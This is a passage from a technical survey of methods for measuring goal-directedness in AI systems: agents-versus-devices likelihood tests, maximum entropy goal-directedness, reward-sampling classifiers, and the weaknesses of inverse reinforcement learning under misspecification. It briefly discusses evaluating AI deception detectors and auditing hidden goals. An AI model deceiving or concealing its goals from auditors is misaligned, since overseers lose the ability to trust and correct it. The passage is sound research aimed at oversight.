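The same formulas apply to the robot that always switches between rooms A and B. Suppose an observer watches it for 20 steps, ten in each room, and uses the room as the context. With only two actions, the device formula gives a probability of $10!/11! = 1/11$ for each room. The probability for both rooms is therefore 1/121, a negative log probability of $2\ln 11 \approx 4.8$ nats.

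An agent whose goal is to be in room A should stay when it is in A and switch when it is in B. The pacing robot therefore makes the best move ten times out of 20, and the agent formula gives

$$\frac{1}{21} \times \frac{1}{\binom{20}{10}} = \frac{1}{21 \times 184{,}756} = \frac{1}{3{,}879{,}876}$$

This is about 15.2 nats, and the result for room B is the same. The odds favour the device by roughly 32,000 to 1. Letting the agent change goals doesn't help, because the robot would have to change goals at every step, and 19 changes would carry a penalty of more than 50 nats.

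Now suppose the observer adds a third goal, "switching". All the robot's moves are best for this goal, so the goal scores 1/21. The average over three goals is about 1/63, or 4.1 nats, slightly better than the device's 4.8. The test now gives a 66% probability that the robot is an agent.

The robot has not changed, and the goal of switching predicts the same behaviour as the rule "always switch". The test favours the agent only because the device formula estimates the robot's habits separately in each room, while the agent formula uses one error rate for both. If the observer allows a device that ignores the room, that device also scores 1/21 and is favoured over the agent by 3 to 1. With the original contexts, more data makes the problem worse. After 200 steps, the odds favour the agent by about 17 to 1, although the two descriptions still predict the same behaviour.

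When the odds are this close, the starting odds also affect the conclusion. An observer who initially thought a device twice as likely as an agent would be almost undecided after the first 20 steps.

Changing the environment can provide better evidence. Suppose someone crosses the robot's wires for another 20 steps, so that it has to choose "stay" to keep moving. The robot can see the change and chooses "stay" each time. If the third goal is "changing rooms", it accounts for all 40 moves, and the agent scores about 1/123. A device with a separate rule for each combination of room and wiring scores $1/11^4$, or 1/14,641, so the agent is ahead by about 119 to 1. Even against a device that ignores the room and responds only to the wiring, which scores 1/441, the agent is ahead by 3.6 to 1. Further kinds of change would widen the gap, since only the device needs a new rule for each one.

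### Choosing the goals and the priors

If adding one goal can reverse the result, the observer needs a principled way to choose the list of possible goals. A longer list isn't always better, because each goal then gets less weight. The triangle that went straight to a balloon counted as an agent when the list had four goals. With about 3,800 equally likely goals, the agent explanation would have lost its advantage over the device explanation, assuming that none of the other goals fitted the path.

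A list of every possible goal would also include goals that copy the behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) generalise this result in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They prove that if the observer can choose the system's beliefs as well as its goal, every deterministic behaviour is uniquely optimal for some combination of the two. For example, the system might believe that it will lose all hope of success if it ever acts differently. The pacing robot might want to be in room A and always believe that it is in room B.

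McGregor and colleagues describe this as a challenge for the 2018 test, because we can't distinguish agents from other systems by whether they are optimal for something. They doubt that such contrived beliefs would ever usefully explain a real system, but their framework can't yet rank one attribution above another.

Constant rewards, which make every policy optimal, are less of a problem. In the 2018 test, an agent chooses with equal probability among equally good moves, so assuming a constant reward predicts its moves no better than coin flips. For the pacing robot, that would score 13.9 nats, much worse than the device.

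To deal with copied behaviour, Orseau and colleagues consider giving simpler descriptions more weight. In an idealized version called the Solomonoff prior, the observer includes every computable device and goal, and gives each a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its description in bits on some reference computer. The description of a goal that copies the behaviour has to include that behaviour, so it will usually be about as long as the device description and have no advantage over it.

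However, under this prior a device can be any program, including one that contains a planner and a goal, so any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding the planner to its description. If the planner takes 500 bits, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed $2^{500}$ to 1, however long the observer watches. Those odds would still be overwhelming, but the limit depends on the planner's length on the chosen computer, not on the system being observed. On a computer with a built-in planner, the limit would be close to even odds.

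The speed prior reduces this problem by giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run. A device with a planner inside it then gets a low weight, because planning is slow. But planning time doesn't count against the agent description, because the observer works out the agent's best moves. Orseau and colleagues warn that if every device can be rewritten as an agent, everything may now look like an agent.

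They suggest compensating by weighting each goal by $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$. The exact size of this penalty is arbitrary, and it applies to sensible goals as well as contrived ones. A goal that takes 10 bits to describe would lose another 6.9 nats, which is as large as the agent's whole advantage on the straight path. The grid experiments avoided these difficulties by using neither prior. They gave equal weight to four goals and used a fixed set of contexts.

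### The thermostat and the Go network

Orseau and colleagues treat a thermostat as a borderline case between a device and an agent, because the rule "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as short as the goal "keep the room close to the setting". This seems right for a thermostat in normal use, where the two descriptions make the same predictions. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, only the rule would still correctly predict what the thermostat does.

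Their other hard case is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its policy network could play at a high level without searching through future moves. A description of the network as a device would be mostly a huge list of weights, while the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short. Orseau and colleagues conclude that even an entirely reactive system can strongly invite the intentional stance. So even if the test decisively classified the network as an agent, that wouldn't show that the network represents the goal or plans towards it.

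The formula is also much harder to apply to AlphaGo than to the grid. An observer can calculate the best move from every square of a small maze, but nobody can do this for every position in Go. The network also plays imperfectly, and its mistakes are unlikely to be random like those of an ε-greedy agent. A weak chess player who is trying to win will often choose a reasonable move that isn't the best. The formula treats that move the same as a blunder, because it only separates the best moves from all the others.

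A better model of mistakes would have to include what the system knows. Dennett's chess player predicts the best move given the computer's information, which may be incomplete or wrong. The general theory in the 2018 paper allows an agent to be uncertain about its environment, but the agents in the grid experiments know the whole map.

An observer of a language model may know neither its goals nor its beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that this leaves intentional descriptions "very underdetermined". An observer can easily catch a language model contradicting itself, but a model that only produces text takes no separate action that could show which statement it believes. The paper suggests that coding models and other software agents may be easier to study, since their actions can conflict with what they say.

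### Applying the test to trained networks

To score a trained network, an observer would need to choose suitable contexts for the device rules as well as suitable goals. For the maze network that was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even behind a wall, the obvious goals are the cheese and the top-right corner. A fair set of device rules would have to include straight-line distance, but the researchers established its influence only by analysing thousands of the network's choices. If the observer's rules used only the cell ahead and the last move, the network might count as an agent merely because the rules were too crude.

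Studies of trained systems often leave out the device hypothesis. For example, Arghal and colleagues scored gpt-oss-20b's moves against an optimal policy but not against any rival set of rules.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) is the later work that comes closest to applying the test. It replaces the likelihood formulas with a classifier trained to tell apart two sets of policies. Xu and Rivera generated one set by choosing actions at random, and the other by drawing random reward functions and finding a good policy for each. If the classifier gives a new policy a probability $p$ of having come from a reward function, the odds $p/(1-p)$ play the same role as $M_g/M_d$. This method doesn't need a short list of goals, but its result still depends on how the researchers draw the reward functions. A second version compares policies for sparse rewards,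 which are close to zero almost everywhere, with policies for dense ones, using sparsity as a proxy for simplicity.

Xu and Rivera tried this on Taxi, a small game with 500 states in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives them to a destination. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, using lookup tables rather than neural networks. The classifiers separated the two groups well, but two checks cast doubt on whether they were detecting goal-directedness. First, Xu and Rivera expected policies produced by tree search, a form of explicit planning, to score higher than the policies the search started from, but they scored about the same. Second, the researchers altered 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops and the policy was no longer optimal for any value function. The classifiers rated these broken policies about as goal-directed as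 the originals. Xu and Rivera report that the second check failed and call the Taxi results inconclusive.

Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on maths problems. In some versions the training signal came from every token of the text, and in others from only ten random tokens or one. A classifier using the models' activations could rank the versions by how sparse the signal had been, even on a different set of problems. This shows that sparse training leaves a detectable trace, but not that it made the models more like agents, because Xu and Rivera didn't test whether a goal predicted the models' behaviour better than a set of rules.

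Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such classifiers can find goals inside networks, because different networks can pursue the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, since the small networks only sorted data points and Xu and Rivera used activations instead of weights. Still, it suggests that a classifier that works on one family of networks may fail on another. The 2018 test avoids this problem because it needs only a record of behaviour.

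## Can goal-directedness be measured without assuming a short list of goals?

The agents-and-devices test needs a list of possible goals, and adding one goal can reverse its result. Later researchers have tried to avoid the list by searching through a continuous range of reward functions or drawing them at random. This removes one arbitrary choice, but the results still depend heavily on what the reward functions are allowed to refer to.

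### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues define goal-directedness by how well a utility function predicts behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), turns this definition into a number. For a given utility function, they consider soft-optimal policies at every level of competence, from random to perfect, and pick the one that best predicts the system's choices. They then subtract the score that uniform guessing would get:

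$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \left(\log \pi_{\beta}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the soft-optimal policy for $U$, $\beta$ sets how sharply it favours good actions, and $|A|$ is the number of actions.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The candidate utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A soft-optimal mouse would go towards the cheese with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})$, which equals 0.8 when $\beta = \ln 2$. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then

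$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

Guessing would score $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19 nats per choice. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

Fitting $\beta$ separately for each utility function makes the units of utility irrelevant. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the average log probability for the perfect mouse would be −0.13 if the cheese were worth 1 and −0.018 if it were worth 2 (with matching penalties for missing it), although both utilities express the same preference. The fit also allows negative values of $\beta$, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this counterintuitive could add a minus sign to the score.

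The MEG score measures the evidence for a goal over random behaviour. Over 20 choices, 0.19 nats per choice adds up to odds of about 47 to 1 in favour of the goal. But random behaviour is a weak baseline. The rule "go towards the smell of cheese 80% of the time" predicts the mouse exactly as well as the goal does, and MEG doesn't compare the two, so a high score can't show that a system is an agent rather than a device.

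### Searching for the utility function

If the observer doesn't know what the system might want, they can choose some variables, such as the mouse's position or whether it gets the cheese, and take the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. For the cheese variable, there are effectively only three possibilities: wanting cheese, wanting to avoid it and being indifferent.

With more variables, an algorithm has to search for the utility function and $\beta$ that best fit the policy. It starts with a guess at both, computes the soft-optimal policy, and compares how much utility that policy and the real one get. If the real policy gets more, the algorithm raises $\beta$. It also adjusts the utility function to favor outcomes that the real policy reaches more often than the soft-optimal one does. This is close to maximum causal entropy IRL, except that the algorithm measures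 how good the best fit is and can use utility functions that aren't weighted sums of chosen features.

The pacing robot's goal-directedness score depends on which variables are chosen. A soft-optimal robot with a fixed utility for each room would go to room A with the same probability from either room. The pacing robot goes to each room half the time, so the best such model is a coin flip, and the robot's goal-directedness towards rooms is zero. If utility can depend on the action, a utility for choosing "switch" predicts every move, and the robot gets the maximum score. The measure no longer needs a list of goals, but the score now depends on the list of variables in much the same way.

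MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and earns 10 per step in a goal square at the top right, −10 on the cliff squares along the top row, and −1 anywhere else. Wind sometimes blows it one square towards the cliff. For the search, a small neural network assigned a utility to each square. In one experiment, the researchers enlarged the goal area to up to four squares and scored the optimal policy for each size. In another, they scored policies that sometimes moved at random.

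| Policy | Score for the environment's reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random choices | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% random choices | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random choices | 0.008 | 0.09 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal area grows, because more policies do well by accident. The searched score stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the true reward does. So the measure gives a higher score to a narrower goal than the one the policy was built to maximize. In the first row, the search did worse than the true reward. The search can therefore miss the best utility function,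 so its score is only a lower bound on the best possible score.

The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 is more worrying for IRL. A policy that makes 90% of its choices optimally seems strongly goal-directed, but the measure gives almost no evidence that it pursues the environment's reward. The likely cause is the behavioural model. The best $\beta$ is the one at which the soft-optimal policy gets as much reward as the real one. Random moves near a cliff lose a lot of reward, and a soft-optimal policy that loses that much has to be highly random everywhere. The search also found a utility function that scored 26.1, so an observer who trusted that fit would conclude that the policy was pursuing something quite different from the reward it was built on.

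### The pseudo-terminal goals theorem

An auditor may worry about goals whose results lie far in the future. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that helps with this. Suppose a system's decisions $D$ are connected to some later outcome $T$ only through earlier variables $S$. Then the system is at least as goal-directed towards $S$ as towards $T$:

$$\text{MEG}_T(D) \leq \text{MEG}_S(D)$$

The proof builds a utility function on $S$ by giving each value $s$ the utility it leads to on average:

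$$U_S(s) = \sum_t P(t \mid s)\, U_T(t)$$

Every policy then has the same expected utility under $U_S$ as under $U_T$, so both functions predict the same behaviour. A system pursuing a goal for next week must therefore also look goal-directed with respect to tomorrow's state of the world, and the auditor can detect this without waiting a week.

The condition is strict, and here it requires the variables in $S$ to include where the cheese is. The mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese, but a mouse that always finds the cheese goes left half the time and right half the time, so it scores zero for position alone. The theorem also means that MEG can't show whether a system values tomorrow's state for its own sake or only for what it leads to, and a recovered reward has the same ambiguity.

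### Actions, text and new situations

At one extreme, an observer could measure goal-directedness towards variables that include the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score, given a flexible enough class of utility functions, because one of those functions rewards exactly the actions the policy takes. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

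The measure still fails when a model samples its text at random. The log-policy reward reproduces any such policy's exact probabilities, so the model's score per token would be the logarithm of its vocabulary size minus the entropy of its choices. That score only measures how predictable the text is, so a model that wrote the same word forever would get the highest score.

The measure is more informative about things that the text affects, such as whether a program passes its tests or a user agrees to a purchase. The observer should also include the instructions among the variables. Otherwise, a model that reliably pursues whatever goal it is given will not appear goal-directed. But the calculation requires running many different policies in the environment to see what they achieve, which is easy with a program's tests and much harder with human users.

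The definition is about prediction, but the calculation measures fit, because it scores the utility function and $\beta$ on the same behaviour used to choose them. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if one different action at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. To test whether the utility function and $\beta$ predict behaviour, a researcher would have to keep both fixed, change the environment and score the predictions there.

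### Sampling rewards at random

Xu and Rivera, whose classifiers separate reward-based policies from random ones, avoid choosing a goal by averaging over random rewards. The score that the classifiers estimate is a ratio:

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{optimal for a random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random actions})}$$

A policy that is optimal for many rewards gets a high score.

The pacing robot can be scored by hand because it has only four deterministic policies. Random actions produce each one 25% of the time. If each room gets a random reward, the optimal policy settles in the better room. Settling in A and settling in B are each optimal half the time, twice the random rate, so each scores 2, while pacing scores 0. The result changes if each of the four moves (staying in A, staying in B, and switching in either direction) gets its own random reward. With a discount rate close to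 1, pacing is then optimal when the average of the two switching rewards is higher than both staying rewards. For uniformly distributed rewards, the probability of this is 7/24, so pacing scores about 1.17 and counts as slightly more goal-directed than a random policy.

A score above 1 is evidence that a policy came from some reward, but it doesn't identify which one. The more rewards a policy is optimal for, the harder it is to infer which one produced it. As with MEG, the score compares this explanation with randomness rather than with a sensible set of habits.

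Xu and Rivera favour sparse rewards to exclude contrived ones. A sparse reward takes little space to describe, and a policy may have to look many steps ahead to collect it. They contrast this with a more ambitious measure by AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy, which covers every computable utility function. Roughly, a policy scores high if some utility function is much shorter to write down than any policy that does as well on it as the observed one. A utility function that copies the policy doesn't raise the score, because it is about as long as the policy. This measure is close to what the prediction reading requires, but it depends on the lengths of shortest programs, which aren't computable.

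Even sparse rewards are hard to use directly. An environment with ten states and four actions has over a million deterministic policies, too many to estimate the probability of each, so Xu and Rivera use classifiers. For training, they generated 10,000 such environments, each with an action in every state that leaves the agent where it is. They found optimal policies for random rewards in half of the environments and assigned random policies in the rest.

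The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state, followed by the number of other states within reach of those it visited, and then how long it took to fall into a loop. Reward-based policies tended to keep moving and keep many states within reach, as earlier theoretical work on power-seeking had predicted. But these features failed to separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. In environments with random transitions, the optimal policies for 10,000 random rewards were spread almost evenly, and none appeared more than three times, so the ratio can hardly distinguish anything there.

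The classifier may therefore have learned to treat movement as a sign of goal-directedness. Xu and Rivera's tests on policies trained to play the Taxi game support this suspicion. When they replaced many of the actions that left the taxi in place, the classifier, to their surprise, rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals. When they scrambled the actions but kept each policy's habit of staying or moving, the rating didn't change. A policy that always moved would presumably get a high rating.

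The LLaMA-2-7B experiment, which varied how many tokens contributed to the training signal, is further from the definition. Even with one token, the signal specified the correct token. This is ordinary imitation, which doesn't require the model to plan towards a distant reward. The classifier was over 70% accurate in the dense case, and it labelled a model trained on human preferences between pairs of answers as sparse, with about 66% accuracy.

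The classifier therefore detects traces of fine-tuning, which Xu and Rivera acknowledge may be quirks of the process they used. The ratio for small environments measures fit, with some preference for simple rewards. The activation classifier uses the network's internal activations, as the mechanism reading requires, but it doesn't test whether the network represents a goal or uses one.

### Does a model use the abilities it has?

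Both measures can mistake incompetence for a lack of goals. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how far a model uses its abilities for the goal in its prompt:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{best performance given its abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

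A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, even if it did badly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

The tasks involve blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every reading has an error of about 10%, so measuring carefully means taking several readings and averaging them. The researchers test how well a model can measure by asking it only to estimate one block's height. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if it made errors as large as those in the test while building.

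With four blocks, a random pair makes a tower 15 cm high on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose a model can measure blocks well enough to average 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most weren't fully goal-directed. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring, though the gap was within the margin of error. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, then continued with "However, for now, I'll proceed" and built a poor tower.

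Longer prompts don't fully explain the decline. Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when the models had to organize the work themselves. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, and in a similar order in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. But these models are now well out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones.

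Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but its performance stayed well below what its abilities allowed. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry in five models of about the same age. Describing a task as pointless reliably reduced effort and quality, while encouragement had mixed effects.

A low score doesn't show that a model has no goal. Developers often train models to be brief and finish promptly, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge could conflict with careful measuring. A model that stops after one reading might be maximizing tower height minus a fixed penalty for each step, and an IRL method could fit that penalty. Such a model would take extra measurements when two blocks look almost equal in height, because another reading could change its choice, whereas a model that measures everything once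 out of habit would not.

This measure comes closer than the others to testing the prediction reading, because it uses a model's performance on small tasks to forecast how a maximizer with the same abilities would do on a larger one. However, it tests only the goal researchers put in the prompt. It can show that this goal leaves some behaviour unexplained, but it can't find a goal that would explain the rest.

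### Are these measures objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that any such measure reveals an objective property of a system. They object that an observer can always describe a goal in more detail. MEG makes this problem worse because any utility function of a coarse description is also a utility function of a more detailed one, so adding detail can raise the score but never lower it. An observer who looked only for the highest score would keep adding detail until the goal described the behaviour itself.

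Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about unreachable goals is weaker. If there is no cheese in the maze, every strategy is equally good at getting it, so a mouse wandering at random behaves optimally. The same is true of a stone assigned the goal of getting cheese, or of a mouse beside a black hole that will swallow it wherever it goes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a utility it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in these cases, so technically all behaviour is equally goal-directed. But if the score measures evidence, zero is the right answer, because behaviour that makes no difference to a goal provides no evidence about it. They think Everitt and colleagues' correction for ability might help, but its formula divides zero by zero in these cases, because the best possible performance equals random performance.

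Other agents cause a more practical difficulty. If two mice can both smell the cheese and see each other move, and one walks away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The first may be reasoning about the second in the same way. The causal diagrams behind MEG don't allow this circular reasoning. Game theory can handle it, but the observer must first decide whether the mice are cooperating or competing, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer could treat the second mouse as a fixed part of the environment, but the score would then hold only until that mouse changed its behaviour.

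Rajcic and Søgaard also do not expect looking inside the system to answer the question, because a goal need not be stored there. They cite a study of mice whose brain activity tracked their progress through a task, apparently without needing to represent the particular goal. They prefer to observe how AI systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts much of this but still defends formal measures. Attributing a goal is an interpretation, but a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate goals. Two observers who choose the same variables and the same class of utility functions should agree on the score unless the search fails. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to treating the measures as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

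This reply is good enough for an auditor only if the scores help predict something. On its training levels, the CoinRun agent would probably score highly both for reaching the coin and for reaching the right-hand end. Researchers learned which description to trust only by moving the coin. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour under such changes might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

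## What does inverse reinforcement learning return when there is no coherent objective?

An IRL algorithm returns a reward whether or not the observed system has one. The standard methods adjust a reward until the policy it implies matches the recorded behaviour as closely as possible, and they return that reward even if the match is poor. If the system runs on habits, the result may be a flat reward that predicts nothing, or a definite preference that the system doesn't have. More data will make the estimate more precise without making it more accurate.

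### Matching averages

Maximum causal entropy IRL usually starts from a list of features, which are measurable facts about a situation or an action, such as "the robot is in room A". The reward is a weighted sum of the features, $\theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$, and the algorithm has to find the weights $\theta$. As Gleave and Toyer describe it, the algorithm works much like the search for a best-fitting utility function in maximum entropy goal-directedness. It raises the weights of features that occur less often under the current soft-optimal policy than in the data, and lowers the weights of those that occur more often:

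$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]\right)$$

The algorithm stops when the averages match. This is a sensible target if the demonstrator maximizes some weighted sum of the features, because any policy with the same averages earns the same reward, even if the observer gets the weights wrong. If the demonstrator has no such reward, the guarantee does not apply, but the algorithm runs the same way.

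Many policies can share the same averages, and the method picks the most random of them. Gleave and Toyer show that, for rewards of this kind, picking that policy is equivalent to choosing the weights that make the data most likely. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes an earlier version of the method as a projection. The policies that the features can express form a surface, and the observed behaviour is a point that may lie off it. The algorithm finds the point on the surface with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data. The recovered reward identifies that point but not how far it is from the data.

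The robot that always switches between rooms A and B is far from the surface. Suppose it is equally likely to start in either room, and the features record only which room it is in. It then spends half its time in each room, as would a robot with a flat reward that chose its moves by coin flip. The feature averages therefore match when all the weights are zero, so the algorithm returns a flat reward, under which each move has a probability of 50%.

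The answer also depends on where the robot starts. If it always starts in A and the discount rate is 0.9, its discounted visit counts are 5.26 for A and 4.74 for B. A coin-flipping robot would have counts of 5.5 and 4.5, so the algorithm has to give B a slightly higher reward, and the fitted robot chooses B 52.6% of the time. If the real robot had started in B, the algorithm would have given A the slightly higher reward. The difference comes from the robot's first move, which discounting weights most heavily.

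Adding a feature for changing rooms removes the misfit. If the weight on this feature is $w$, the soft-optimal robot switches rooms with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$, which is 99.3% when $w$ is 5 but never reaches 100%. The algorithm therefore keeps raising the weight until the researcher or a penalty on large weights stops it, so the final weight reflects the stopping rule more than the strength of any preference.

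### A mild preference for apples

A flat reward at least looks uninformative. In other cases the algorithm returns something that looks like a real preference.

Suppose a policy passes through a series of rooms, each with an apple and a pear, and takes one fruit from each room. It always takes the apple in red rooms and the pear in green ones. 70% of the rooms are red, and its choice doesn't affect which room comes next. The observer's features record only the type of fruit.

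Let the weight on apples be $w$ and the weight on pears be zero. The fitted policy takes an apple with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$, and this has to match the observed 70%:

$$w = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = \ln\frac{7}{3} \approx 0.85$$

The algorithm infers a mild preference for apples, which the policy does not have in any room. It predicts that the policy will choose apples 70% of the time in every room, but the true figure is 100% in red rooms and 0% in green ones.

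A Bayesian observer, who calculates a range of plausible weights instead of a single best one, would become very confident in this result. After $n$ choices, the standard deviation of the posterior distribution is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \times 0.7 \times 0.3}}$$

which is 0.07 when $n$ is 1,000. The estimate is then 0.85 ± 0.07, and indifference between the fruits is 12 standard deviations away.

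Now suppose that only 20% of the rooms are red. The policy takes apples 20% of the time, but the fitted reward still predicts 70%. An observer who refit the reward to the new data would get a weight of −1.39, a fairly strong preference for pears, even though the policy hasn't changed.

The observer can fix this by adding a feature that equals 1 for taking an apple in a red room or a pear in a green one. With a large enough weight, this single feature predicts every choice in any mix of rooms. It may represent a richer objective, or it may be the same habit written as a reward.

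There could be a genuine objective behind the behaviour. Perhaps red rooms keep apples fresh and green rooms keep pears fresh, and the policy wants the freshest fruit. If someone put a rotten apple in a red room, a policy with that objective would take the pear. Both the room-by-fruit reward and the rule "red, apple; green, pear" predict that it would take the apple.

The room-by-fruit reward adds to the rule only if the policy can act to get a match. If a green room had run out of pears, a policy that valued matches might walk to the next green room to find one, whereas the rule doesn't cover where to walk. Even then, the recovered reward would be incomplete. The observer could add 10 to the reward for both fruits in red rooms without changing any of the fitted choices, but a policy with that reward would head for red rooms whenever it could choose. Until someone tests such predictions,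 the room-by-fruit reward is best treated as a restatement of the policy's habit.

### Certainty about the wrong thing

Statisticians have a general account of what happens when no setting of a model matches the process that produced the data. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews it. Let $P_0$ be the true distribution of the data and $P_\theta$ the distribution that the model predicts with parameters $\theta$. Under fairly broad conditions, the posterior concentrates on the parameters that come closest to the truth:

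$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(P_0 \,\|\, P_\theta\right)$$

In the fruit example, $\theta^*$ is $\ln(7/3)$. The width of the posterior measures how uncertain the observer should be about $\theta^*$, and it can be narrow even when the model describes the system very badly. The general result has exceptions. Bochkina describes simulations in which the posterior settled on a blend of models that predicted better than the best single model.

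The width can be wrong even as a measure of uncertainty about $\theta^*$. Let $D$ be the average curvature of the log-likelihood at $\theta^*$ and $V$ the variance of its slope. For $n$ independent observations, the posterior variance is roughly $D^{-1}/n$, but the best estimate actually varies from one dataset to the next with variance

$$\frac{D^{-1} V D^{-1}}{n}$$

which statisticians call the sandwich covariance. The two agree when the model is correct, because $D$ and $V$ are then equal. When they differ, a range that should contain $\theta^*$ in 95% of datasets may do so much more or less often. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) puts no limit on how large this discrepancy can be, and *Variational bagging* (2025) starts from the same mismatch.

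For the fruit policy, ± 0.07 is the right width if the room is drawn independently for each choice. A record of the fruit alone would then be indistinguishable from a noisy apple-lover's, and the model would be correct for that record. The model's failure shows only when the observer also records the rooms. But suppose the policy makes ten choices in each room before moving on. A thousand choices then cover only 100 rooms, and the estimate actually varies by about ± 0.22. The posterior width is still ± 0.07 because the model treats every choice as independent.

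A false assumption in the prior can make the posterior even narrower. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, considers a more limited kind of misspecification, in which some parameter value describes the data but the prior excludes it. The model's best approximation is then the closest value that the prior allows. An observer who was certain that the apple's weight could not exceed 0.5 would get a posterior concentrated just below 0.5, about a fifth as wide as before.

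### Small mistakes in the behavioural model

Even when a system does have a reward, the observer may be slightly wrong about how that reward produces behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how sensitive inverse reinforcement learning is to this kind of error. They compare two rewards by how they rank all possible policies, using a distance that is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated. A small distance limits how much someone could lose by optimizing one reward instead of the other.

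One of their theorems shows that an arbitrarily small change to the observed policy can lead to a reward with an almost opposite ranking. It applies to Boltzmann rationality, maximum causal entropy and any other behavioural model in which small changes to the reward cause small changes to the policy. For example, a policy that takes apples 50.1% of the time gives a weight of 0.004, while one that takes them 49.9% of the time gives −0.004, so always taking apples is ranked first under one reward and last under the other. Ignoring rewards that are close to zero doesn't solve the problem, because a reward can be large in ways that have no effect on behaviour.

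In another theorem, Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer assumes a discount rate that is wrong by any amount, the observer can't rule out some rewards at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one, in any environment where actions make a difference. For example, suppose a robot can reach its destination directly or through an intermediate stop. Its true reward is 1 for the direct route and 0 for the detour, and its true discount rate is 0.89, so it goes directly. The observer assumes a rate of 0.9. A second reward also gives 1 for the direct route, but gives 180 for reaching the stop and −200 for the next step. At a rate of 0.9, the detour is worth $180 - 0.9 \times 200 = 0$, so the observer can't distinguish the two rewards. At the robot's actual rate, the detour is worth $180 - 0.89 \times 200 = 2$, so the second reward favours it.

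The same holds for errors about what actions do. Suppose a robot on an icy grid that tries to go right is equally likely to move directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for any of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on the ice, and if the corresponding leftward moves earn the negatives of these rewards, both produce the same policy. On a dry floor where the robot never slips, it would go right under the first reward function and left under the second.

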